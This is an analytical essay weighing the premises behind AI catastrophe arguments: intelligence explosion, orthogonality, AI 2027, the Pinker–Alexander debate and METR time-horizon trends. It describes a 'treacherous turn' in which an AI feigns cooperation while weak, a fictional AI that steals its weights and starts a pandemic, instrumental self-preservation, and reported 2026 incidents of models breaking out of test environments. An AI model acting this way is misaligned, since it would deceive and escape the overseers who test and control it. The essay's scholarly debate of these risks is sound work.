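# Sceptical critiques of the scientific and economic premises behind AI doom arguments

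## The argument for AI catastrophe and the premises it needs

The catastrophe argument is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, will arrive, probably soon, and will probably kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Its defenders include philosophers, AI researchers and some employees of the companies that build the most advanced systems. Critics often call the position "doomerism", a word few defenders use for their own view. The dispute is partly political, but much of it is about scientific and economic claims concerning what intelligence is, how fast machines improve, how quickly a new technology changes production, and what a trained system ends up pursuing.

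### From Good to *AI 2027*

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, supplied the first step in the argument. Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers usually date to 1965, opens with the hopeful claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The key passage, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us" how to keep it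 under control. Many quotations omit this condition, which appears in the longer version on the e-book site Bookmate, but most of what later writers added to the argument concerns it.

Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not undermine his reasoning. The reasoning does have a gap, because each further improvement may be harder than the last, even for a machine that can design a better one.

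In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defended two theses about what such a machine would pursue. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to share them. Two examples are staying in existence, which lets an agent keep working toward its goal, and keeping its present goals unchanged. In a footnote, Bostrom limited the orthogonality thesis to logical possibility. The thesis implies that high intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but it does not show which goals engineers will in fact produce.

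His book *Superintelligence* (2014) joined these theses to Good's explosion. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an online argument map, gives the central thesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of one. In Oxford University Press' interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom said that most final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. An agent whose only goal was to maximise the number of paperclips might remove people because they could switch it off and because their bodies contain useful atoms.

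One objection is that engineers would test the system first. Bostrom answers with the "treacherous turn", which he describes in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A weak AI with bad goals has reason to cooperate, and it acts on those goals only once nobody can stop it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone,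 everywhere on Earth, will die". A sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, agrees if "probably" is added before "dies".

The book's argument starts from how large language models are made. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, and use an optimisation procedure to adjust them until the system performs well, rather than writing it line by line. As a result, no one can tell from the weights what the system will do. The book argues that training for success also tends to produce behaviour that looks like wanting, as when a chess program defends its queen. These wants may differ from what the trainer intended, just as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. A superintelligence with unintended goals would have little reason to keep people around, and would defeat them as easily as a modern army would defeat a cavalry regiment from 1825.

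Three chapters then tell the story of Sable, an imaginary AI that steals its own weights, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus objects that the story depends on people being very careless. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague.

The fourth text, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario that starts with near-future AI agents and follows them month by month. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the turning point comes in mid-2027, when a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates most of its research and progress runs ten times as fast. The result is Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. The scenario then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All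 Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the race ending, in which a superintelligent AI fills prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

*AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal, though it also calls its scenario one of many possible futures. Pinker notes that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo later pushed his timeline back, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and critics found errors in the forecasting model behind the dates. The scenario's detail makes it easier to check than anything in Good or Bostrom. It also makes the whole sequence less likely than any single step in it, which readers can easily forget when the story is good.

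### The six premises

The four texts share a set of premises, though they lean on them unequally.

| Premise | What must be true | What rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | General problem-solving ability exists, and machines can have far more of it than people do. | Feedback and power. With a ceiling near the human level, self-improvement soon runs out of room and no AI outclasses its human opponents. |
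| Timing | Present methods will soon produce AI that can do AI research. | The date of the feedback premise, and of the fast version of everything after it. |
| Feedback | AI research done by AI will keep speeding itself up. | The sudden versions of the economy and power premises, in which people have no time to respond. |
| Economy | The resulting AI will quickly transform production and the physical world. | The power premise, wherever an AI would need factories, robots or energy that people do not run for it. |
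| Goals | Such AI will probably have goals that conflict with human survival or control. | The half of the power premise that concerns motive. |
| Power | Such AI could defeat human opposition and would gain by doing so. | The catastrophic conclusion itself. |

The goals premise depends on how engineers train AI systems and hardly at all on when the systems arrive or how fast they improve, so evidence about economic growth does not affect it. The power premise is the most open to doubt, because doubts about ability, the economy and goals all apply to it, and there are further reasons to question it. Even a very capable AI with hostile goals might lose a conflict with people, or might do better by trading with them than by fighting them.

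### Possible, near, catastrophic

People on both sides conflate the claims that superintelligence is possible, that it is near and that it will be catastrophic. The first needs only the ability premise. The second needs the timing premise, and usually the feedback premise to explain how AI would get from competent research to superintelligence. The third needs the goals and power premises, and some versions also rely on the economy premise.

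The defenders separate these claims. Bostrom answered "Nobody knows" when asked how long it would be before a machine becomes superintelligent, and he asked readers to spread their probability over a wide range of dates. Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on dates and insist only that the technology will predictably come at some point. Showing that superintelligence is fifty years away would therefore answer *AI 2027* but barely weaken the arguments of Bostrom or of Yudkowsky and Soares.

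Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, is a critic who accepts part of the argument. He debated self-improving AI with Yudkowsky online in late 2008 and returned to the subject in 2014 after reading Bostrom. In a blog post quoted in the wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he finds it plausible that machines will "eventually" be better than people at nearly all mental tasks, which doesn't commit him to its happening soon. He finds it hard to accept a "local explosion", in which one machine, from one project with a tiny share of the world's resources, becomes overwhelmingly capable within weeks. Without a local explosion, the argument loses the scenario in which a lone machine overpowers everyone before they can react. A reader can consistently accept Hanson's first claim while putting superintelligence a century away and expecting many competing systems under ordinary law and markets.

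### Routes that need fewer premises

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines two routes to catastrophe before listing the argument's gaps. In the rapid route, superhuman AI destroys humanity through extreme capability, which may come from an intelligence explosion or from "highly destructive ideas" that minds only mildly smarter than humans could reach. In the gradual route, AI systems accumulate power and resources because their greater intelligence lets them get more of both than people can on average. They gain control of the future without any single decisive event.

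The gradual route does not need the feedback premise. It does not need the timing premise either, because it could start late and take many decades. It does need AI to become widespread in the economy, though not quickly, and to have goals that conflict with human control. It also needs a weaker form of the power premise, in which AI systems out-compete people and people fail to take control back. That failure is far from certain, because a slow change gives people time to pass laws, improve training methods and reconsider.

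In the Sable story, unusually, the pandemic comes before the self-improvement. If the feedback premise were false, the story would lose the self-replicating factories and space probes at its end, but the plague would remain. *AI 2027* depends more on this premise because it puts automated research first and derives nearly everything else from it.

Other dangers don't require AI systems to have goals that conflict with human ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a century of technological progress in a few years, whose consequences include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. People could bring about both with obedient machines. These dangers fall outside the catastrophe argument as defined above, but refuting the premise about goals does not rule them out. More generally, refuting a premise weakens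 only the versions of the argument that use it.

### The critics, and September 2026

Economists such as Hanson mostly question the feedback and economy premises, because they study how bottlenecks slow growth and how gains spread across many firms. Philosophers examine the concepts. Shannon Vallor, for example, objects to the picture of human beings as an inferior sort of machine. Among cognitive scientists, Steven Pinker has criticised doom scenarios since *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction". Computer scientists ask whether present training methods can lead to superintelligence. Some of the most detailed objections come from people, such as Grace and Collier, who take AI risk seriously but reject particular steps in the argument. Collier, who has read years of internal safety debate, complains in *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky and Soares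 do not fully explain some of their premises.

The dispute became public news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

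The magazine Prospect complained that the warnings were years old and that journalists had hardly questioned them. It also quoted Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, on the danger of building regulation around "a future fantasy". This objection is about where attention goes, and it could be right even if all six premises were true. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he lacked the obvious financial motive to exaggerate. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. His testimony is good evidence of what some insiders believe, but the summer's incidents bear more directly on the premises because they involve the behaviour of actual systems.

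### How to test a premise

A premise is worth debating once it is specific enough to be wrong. Testing it then means identifying an observation that would falsify it, checking the data, and considering how the other side responds to them.

Stated narrowly, the feedback premise requires that AI systems doing AI research speed it up by more than its growing difficulty slows it down. It would be false if each gain took so much more work than the last that extra machine labour could not keep up. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, gives figures that bear on this. Annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The gain per billion dollars therefore fell from about 0.31 points to about 0.014, a factor of more than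 twenty.

A defender's strong reply is that MMLU scores stop at 100 per cent, so a model that already scores 90 cannot gain 16 points, however much it improves. The figures could reflect either a real slowdown or the test's upper limit, and a measure without a ceiling would be needed to distinguish between them.

El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should lower confidence in one. It should do so only slightly, because Good's claim was about machines that can already design better machines. No such machines existed for nearly all of that period, so the claim went untested. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they treat a story as probable because they see no contradiction in it.

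The goals premise is harder to test in this way because of the treacherous turn. If a dangerous AI would behave well while weak, then good behaviour in the laboratory is equally consistent with the premise being true or false. A defender who relies on this should say what other observation would count against the premise, perhaps one from methods that examine a system's internal workings. The critic needs evidence about how systems behave when they have something to gain and nobody appears to be watching.

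## Can intelligence rise far above the human level?

Critics make two objections to the ability premise, one stronger than the other. The strong objection is that superintelligence is incoherent, because "smarter than a human" does not refer to anything a machine could have more of. The weak objection is that a machine could be much smarter than people but would still achieve less than proponents of the catastrophe argument suppose, because some problems cannot be solved with more intelligence. Critics often make both objections at once, and a good case for the weak one can then seem to support the strong one.

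### One quantity or many skills

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, brought the strong objection to a wide audience in his essay *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI, including that AI will become a general-purpose intelligence like ours and that intelligence "can be expanded without limit", and held that no evidence to date supported any of them. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns better than any person could, and a calculator is better at arithmetic than everyone, yet neither is smarter than a human. Kelly expects each new machine to have its own mix of strengths, so he thinks it is meaningless to ask whether one is smarter overall.

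Steven Pinker made a similar case in 2022, in a debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He asked who cares whether the best driving system would also make a good babysitter, and said that only someone who thinks of intelligence as "some all-powerful elixir" would expect it to. In a later round, he objected to combining search, pattern-matching and many other mechanisms into one "global variable". He wrote that people can define superintelligence, just as they can define a miracle, a perpetual motion machine or a square circle.

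These comparisons involve different kinds of impossibility. A square circle contradicts itself, while a perpetual motion machine is easy to describe but would break the laws of thermodynamics. To show that superintelligence is impossible in either sense, a critic has to find a contradiction in the idea or name a law of nature that a mind much better than ours would break. The observation that intelligence consists of many mechanisms doesn't establish either point.

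Kelly's argument also doesn't undermine the definition of superintelligence, which doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. Suppose we compare a machine with the best human at each of a thousand kinds of intellectual work. If the machine is far better at 990 of them, it is superintelligent in the sense that matters here, whatever mechanisms it uses. A common scale is needed only when each side is better at something important, as in the squirrel example. Kelly is therefore right about calculators, but his argument is no reason to think a machine couldn't outperform humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work.

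A machine could rise far above the human level without a new kind of intelligence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a straightforward example, a "speed superintelligence", which thinks as a human does but much faster. A machine that did a thousand years of a good mathematician's work in one year would be superhuman by any ordinary standard.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

The same dispute resumed in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that staged debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and offered written arguments instead.

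Pinker argues, in a passage Alexander quotes in his reply, that doom scenarios treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extrapolate it from animals to dull humans, to smart humans and finally to an omniscient machine. He answers that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The claim about knowledge is the weak objection, and it could be true even if the rest of the argument were false.

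Alexander says he needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so at some point the series will pass the human level. He also criticises Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. By Alexander's account, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, and GPT-4 then solved these problems easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that models at the time could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". This is weaker evidence against Pinker, since a person can doubt exponential improvement and still expect improvement.

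Pinker has conceded part of this. He admitted in a September letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a report in The Decoder.

The failed forecasts are good evidence that Pinker's view of intelligence was a poor guide to the next few years of AI, but much weaker evidence about where progress ends. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, and argues that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this at the human level or at any other particular point. This fairly answers anyone who assumes that human ability is a natural ceiling. But the premise requires the ceiling to be *far* above the human level, and our ignorance of where it is doesn't establish that.

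There is better evidence that the human level is not an upper limit. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither constraint applies to a data centre. In chess, the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. The best programs are rated about 3600 on computer lists, though these do not line up exactly with human ratings. Under the usual rating formula, a player who is *d* points stronger can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game. A lead of 700 points gives about 0.98, so the highest-rated human in history could expect to score roughly two points in a hundred games against such a program.

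Chess is an unusually favourable case, because a program can be given all the rules, practise freely and get the result of each game at once. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can play perfectly and always get at least a draw, so no amount of intelligence will beat that child. The room for improvement above the human level depends on the task, so the question needs a separate answer for each thing a superintelligence is supposed to do.

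Alexander cites a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and others, which "proves" that machines can never be larger than people. Its argument is that size is a confused idea, since a snake is long but not tall and a bubble has a large surface with hardly anything in it, so nobody should speculate about machines bigger than humans. Alexander replies that a cruise ship is still bigger than a human. Words like "bigger" are useful in extreme cases even though they are ambiguous in close ones.

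The parody defeats the strong objection by using the same form of argument to reach an absurd conclusion. It is less effective against the weak objection, because everyone already knows that very large objects can exist, and nobody infers what a ship can do from its size alone.

Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November. Hollis Robbins judged the exchange satirically, in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026). She gave Pinker a point for "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir" and asked of Alexander's machine, "Smarter at what?" That is a good question for any defender whose story depends on a particular feat. But calling intelligence a mechanism does little to rebut the ability premise, because some mechanisms are far more powerful than others, as a jet engine is than a steam engine.

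### What a single factor shows

Alexander also argues that intelligence behaves somewhat like one quantity. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*, which he notes that Pinker himself has defended. In an email discussion with Pinker in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, the political writer Richard Hanania suggested that disputes over *g* led people to imagine one linear scale running across species and machines.

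Alexander thinks the scale has a real basis. By his account, psychologists have found a general factor among rats, Reader, Hager and Laland found one in primates, and MacLean and colleagues extended something similar to birds. He suggests that the factor may depend on something as simple as the number of neurons. But these studies don't all measure the same thing. A factor among rats shows that a rat good at one task tends to be good at others, while a factor across species shows that some species do better than others on many measures. The number of neurons also can't be the whole explanation, since African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, most of them in the cerebellum.

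For AI systems, he cites a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance (a measure of spread) in language models' scores on tests ranging from grammar and trivia to software engineering. A model that is better than others at grammar, for example, is usually better at programming too.

A simplified case shows how strong this pattern is. Take ten tests, rescale each so that its variance is 1, and suppose that every pair has the same correlation *r*. The total variance is then 10, and the largest single factor accounts for 1 + 9*r* of it. If the tests were uncorrelated, *r* would be 0 and the factor would account for 10 per cent. For the factor to account for 80 per cent, *r* has to be about 0.78. The skills of existing models are therefore closely connected, which counts against the view that progress in one is unrelated to progress in another.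 The 80 per cent describes the whole set of tests, however, and the share may be higher or lower on a particular test.

The calculation does not depend on how high the scores are. If every model scored twenty points lower on every test, the correlations would stay the same. Ten mediocre systems could therefore produce the same factor of 80 per cent as ten brilliant ones.

As a comparison, children's height, shoe size, reach and vocabulary all increase between the ages of two and sixteen. A single factor, roughly age, would account for most of the differences among children of mixed ages. It would be a mistake to conclude that large feet improve vocabulary, and a worse one to conclude that people keep growing at the same rate into adulthood. The factor also doesn't predict what a person will do with a large vocabulary.

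Newer AI models usually have more computing power and data behind them, and their developers work on many skills at once. These factors play the same part in AI as age does in people. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear even where no general faculty exists. If the mind contains many small, separate abilities and every test draws on a large sample of them, the samples overlap and the scores correlate. Pinker's view of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms is therefore compatible with the 80 per cent figure.

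Alexander could accept all of this. He thinks an AI's intelligence depends on the number of adjustable weights in the model and the amount of training data. If increasing these inputs improves nearly every skill, a developer doesn't have to care whether the improvement comes from one faculty or a thousand. The size of the improvement from each further increase does matter, but it can't be worked out from a factor calculated from existing models.

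The research organisation Epoch AI has built a related measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It deals with the problem that affected El Louadi's figures, because harder tests can measure further progress once models reach the top of the old ones. A rising index is good evidence that models are still improving. But its points have no fixed meaning outside the tests, so a ten-point gain does not correspond to any known increase in money earned, diseases cured or opponents defeated.

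Differences between skills that the main factor does not explain also matter. Current AI systems are "spiky", meaning they outperform people at many tasks but fail at others that people find easy. Alexander expects continued progress to eventually lift even the weak skills above the human level. This is plausible for skills that depend on the same inputs as the strong ones, but it assumes that none of them levels off early. A single weak skill can also ruin a plan that needs it at every step.

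### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, raised a different objection in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not be able to live as an octopus does. A person raised without other people does not develop ordinary human abilities, and even a gifted adult relies on language, books, tools and institutions that earlier generations built. In Chollet's view, most of our intelligence is in our civilisation rather than in our heads. He added that people with extraordinary IQs seldom make extraordinary discoveries, and concluded that a lack of brainpower cannot be what holds most people back.

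Chollet supported the first part with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than any other when averaged over *all* possible problems. A method that is good at some problems must therefore be bad at others. Yudkowsky replied that year that the real world is not a random sample of all possible problems. It has regularities, and a mind that exploits them can do well at tasks it has never met before. Humans evolved to hunt and gather, yet they built Moon rockets without evolving a separate faculty for it. This reply seems right, because the theorem rules out a perfectly universal problem-solver and neither side's argument depends on one.

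The point about civilisation is harder to answer, though it applies less to AI than it did in 2017, because language models are now trained on much of what people have written, and users connect them to search engines, computers and one another. The comparison with high-IQ individuals is weak. Exceptional people differ only slightly from other people, and there is only one of each, whereas a company can run many copies of its best model and assign them all to the same problem.

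Part of Chollet's objection still holds after a machine has learned all that. People collected human knowledge over centuries of trial and error, and an AI can learn it with little of that effort. To go further, the AI has to add new knowledge, and some of this will depend on events in the world that it can't speed up.

### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a more sweeping attack in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI) an unscientific myth. The term commonly means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Mueller reviewed writing from computer science, economics and philosophy and concluded that the fear of extinction depends on three connected fallacies. *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024),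 in which his institute's Internet Governance Project announced an earlier version of the paper, had already listed them.

One fallacy Mueller alleges is the idea that a machine could have a general intelligence akin to human cognition. If he means that machines will not think as people do, he may well be right, but the catastrophe argument does not depend on that resemblance. If he means that no machine can be competent across a wide range of tasks, the evidence is against him. One language model can already translate, write programs and answer questions about chemistry, and the single factor shows that such skills improve together. Generality is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it.

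Another fallacy is anthropomorphism, attributing human goals, desires and an urge for self-preservation to machines. Pinker, quoted in the introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, makes a related complaint about scenarios that project "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Some popular stories deserve this criticism, but Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis doesn't, because it derives self-preservation from the pursuit of almost any goal and not from human instincts. Whether trained systems have stable goals at all is an empirical question. It belongs to the goals premise, because a machine could be far more capable than any human without having any goals.

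Mueller's remaining target is the assumption that superior calculating intelligence would bring unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions. He is right that a machine much better than humans at intellectual work would not necessarily be able to do whatever it likes, and authors who assume it would, without argument, have left out the hardest part of their case. But careful defenders claim only that the machine would have enough power to defeat its opponents, which may be far less than unlimited power.

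Only some uses of the term "AGI" are unscientific. A claim about AGI is unscientific if no observation could contradict it, but a claim that a system will outperform professionals at a stated list of tasks by a stated date is as testable as any other forecast.

### Limits set by observation and prediction

The weak objection starts from the fact that reasoning alone cannot supply missing information about the world. If two theories fit all the existing data equally well, even a perfect reasoner needs a new observation to choose between them. Kelly mocked those who overlook this for "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. He wrote that no AI could read all past experiments on nuclear power and produce working fusion within a day.

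Chaotic systems show the limit most precisely, because a small error in measuring their starting state grows exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Halving the initial error then extends the useful forecast by two days, and making the measurements a thousand times as precise extends it by only about twenty. Greater precision gains even less time in the real atmosphere, where errors in smaller eddies grow faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. A more intelligent forecaster can build better models and choose better places to measure, but cannot deduce the starting state to more decimal places than were measured.

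A mathematical proof, unlike a weather forecast, needs no measurements. Alexander counts the Navier–Stokes problem among AI's recent successes. It is a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI says an unreleased model has solved it. Even if the proof holds up, it will not enable anyone to forecast rain a month ahead.

Slow experiments impose another kind of limit. A trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years. Suppose that finding a treatment takes three attempts, each with one year of thought and five years of trial, or eighteen years in total. A machine that thinks instantly but chooses treatments no better than people do would still need fifteen years. A machine that also chooses the right treatment at the first attempt would need five. The example supports both sides, because the last five years remain a limit, but better judgement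 saves ten years while faster thinking saves three.

AlphaFold, the protein-structure program from Google DeepMind, is a real case of the same kind. Biologists had often spent months or years determining the shape of a single protein, and AlphaFold learned to predict most proteins' shapes accurately from their sequences in far less time. It could do this because laboratories had collected about 170,000 structures over half a century for it to learn from. Those data contained much more than people had extracted from them. Critics who appeal to the need for experiments tend to underestimate this, since nobody knows how much more a better reasoner could extract from existing scientific data. The same need for experiments may also slow research on AI itself.

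Defenders also reply that control often does not require prediction. Engineers cannot forecast every eddy around a wing, but they can build aeroplanes that fly safely through turbulence. In a conflict, both sides face the same chaos, and the side that adapts faster has an advantage even if neither can predict far ahead. The weak objection, that chaos limits prediction, therefore does not show that a superintelligence would be harmless.

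The strong objection fails, but the weaker one survives. The concept of superintelligence is not contradictory, and the evidence from chess and from the brain's physical constraints makes abilities above the human level likely in many fields. How far above is unknown and probably varies by field. The limits of observation matter little in a scenario where an AI finds flaws in software, because it can test thousands of ideas in an hour. They matter much more in a scenario where an AI designs a new organism that works perfectly on its first release, and its author should explain where the missing knowledge came from.

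## Do present trends lead to AI that can do AI research?

The timing premise is that present methods will soon produce AI that can do AI research. These methods train large language models on text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Testing the premise requires a measure that can track progress beyond the top score on the MMLU exam, and a rule for projecting that measure forward. Both sides argue mostly about one measure, the time horizon. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025.

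### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives AI agents a large set of software tasks and records how often they succeed. It also times skilled people on the same tasks, or estimates how long they would need. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty. The easiest were 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest could take an expert eight hours. METR then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task length at which this curve predicts a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

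If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours, roughly the level of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in the spring of 2026. Then *b* is about 0.84, and the model succeeds at about 91 per cent of one-hour tasks. Its 99 per cent horizon is only about four minutes, if the curve holds that far down. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do whatever a person does in two working days. The horizon also measures how long tasks take a person, and the AI often takes much less time.

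In January, METR (2026) used 228 tasks to estimate models' time horizons. It estimated about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, extended the measure to a suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months.

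### How far away is a month of work?

A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is a reasonable stand-in for a small research project. The projected time until AI reaches it is the number of doublings between the present horizon and 167 hours, multiplied by the doubling time. Starting from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. Starting from 3.1 hours takes about 5.8.

| Doubling time | From a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours | From an 80 per cent horizon of 3.1 hours |
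|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | 10 months | 17 months |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months | 23 months |
| 207 days (close to the trend since 2019) | 23 months | 39 months |

Counting from spring 2026, the same model and target give dates from early 2027 to mid-2029. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 adds more than nine months at the middle rate and sixteen at the slowest. The choice of target matters as much, since a project that takes a person a full year (about 2,000 hours) needs another 3.6 doublings, or fourteen more months at four months per doubling.

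The November figure allows a rough check on the table. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it in the spring of 2027, which is nearly the same date as in the table's middle row. The trend has held for the half-year since METR measured Mythos Preview, so critics who expect it to fail soon should explain why.

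### Weak spots in the measurement

The trend is least certain for the longest tasks, where forecasters need it most. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. When a model solves most of the hardest tasks, few remain to show the limit of its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about fifteen months of progress if each doubling takes four months. David Rein of METR has also stressed to readers that the measurement is extremely noisy.

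Other errors are smaller. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and cut its estimates of recent models' 50 per cent time horizons by up to 20 per cent, which moves a forecast date by little more than a month.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds a problem with one of METR's assumptions. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In Fithian's fit, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard, while outside that range difficulty rises about as METR assumes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

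Models crossed that easy stretch during 2024, which probably makes the 89-day doubling time too short. But the stretch can't explain all the speed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it at 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 came 2.4 doublings later, after nine months. That is one doubling every 3.7 months. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but this rate agrees with the November update.

Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise of its scale flawed, because METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a person needs and then rates an AI by the tasks it gets right half the time. Human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a machine. Copying out ten thousand numbers takes a person days and a computer almost no time, while spotting the error in a proof may take an expert ten minutes and be beyond every machine.

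The 50 per cent bar matters less when the result is easy to check. If each of five independent attempts has a 50 per cent chance of success, at least one will succeed 97 per cent of the time, so a company with an automatic test can run the agent five times and keep the version that passes. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In research, checking an answer often takes as long as producing it, and in those cases a system that is wrong half the time saves little work.

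### Benchmarks and real work

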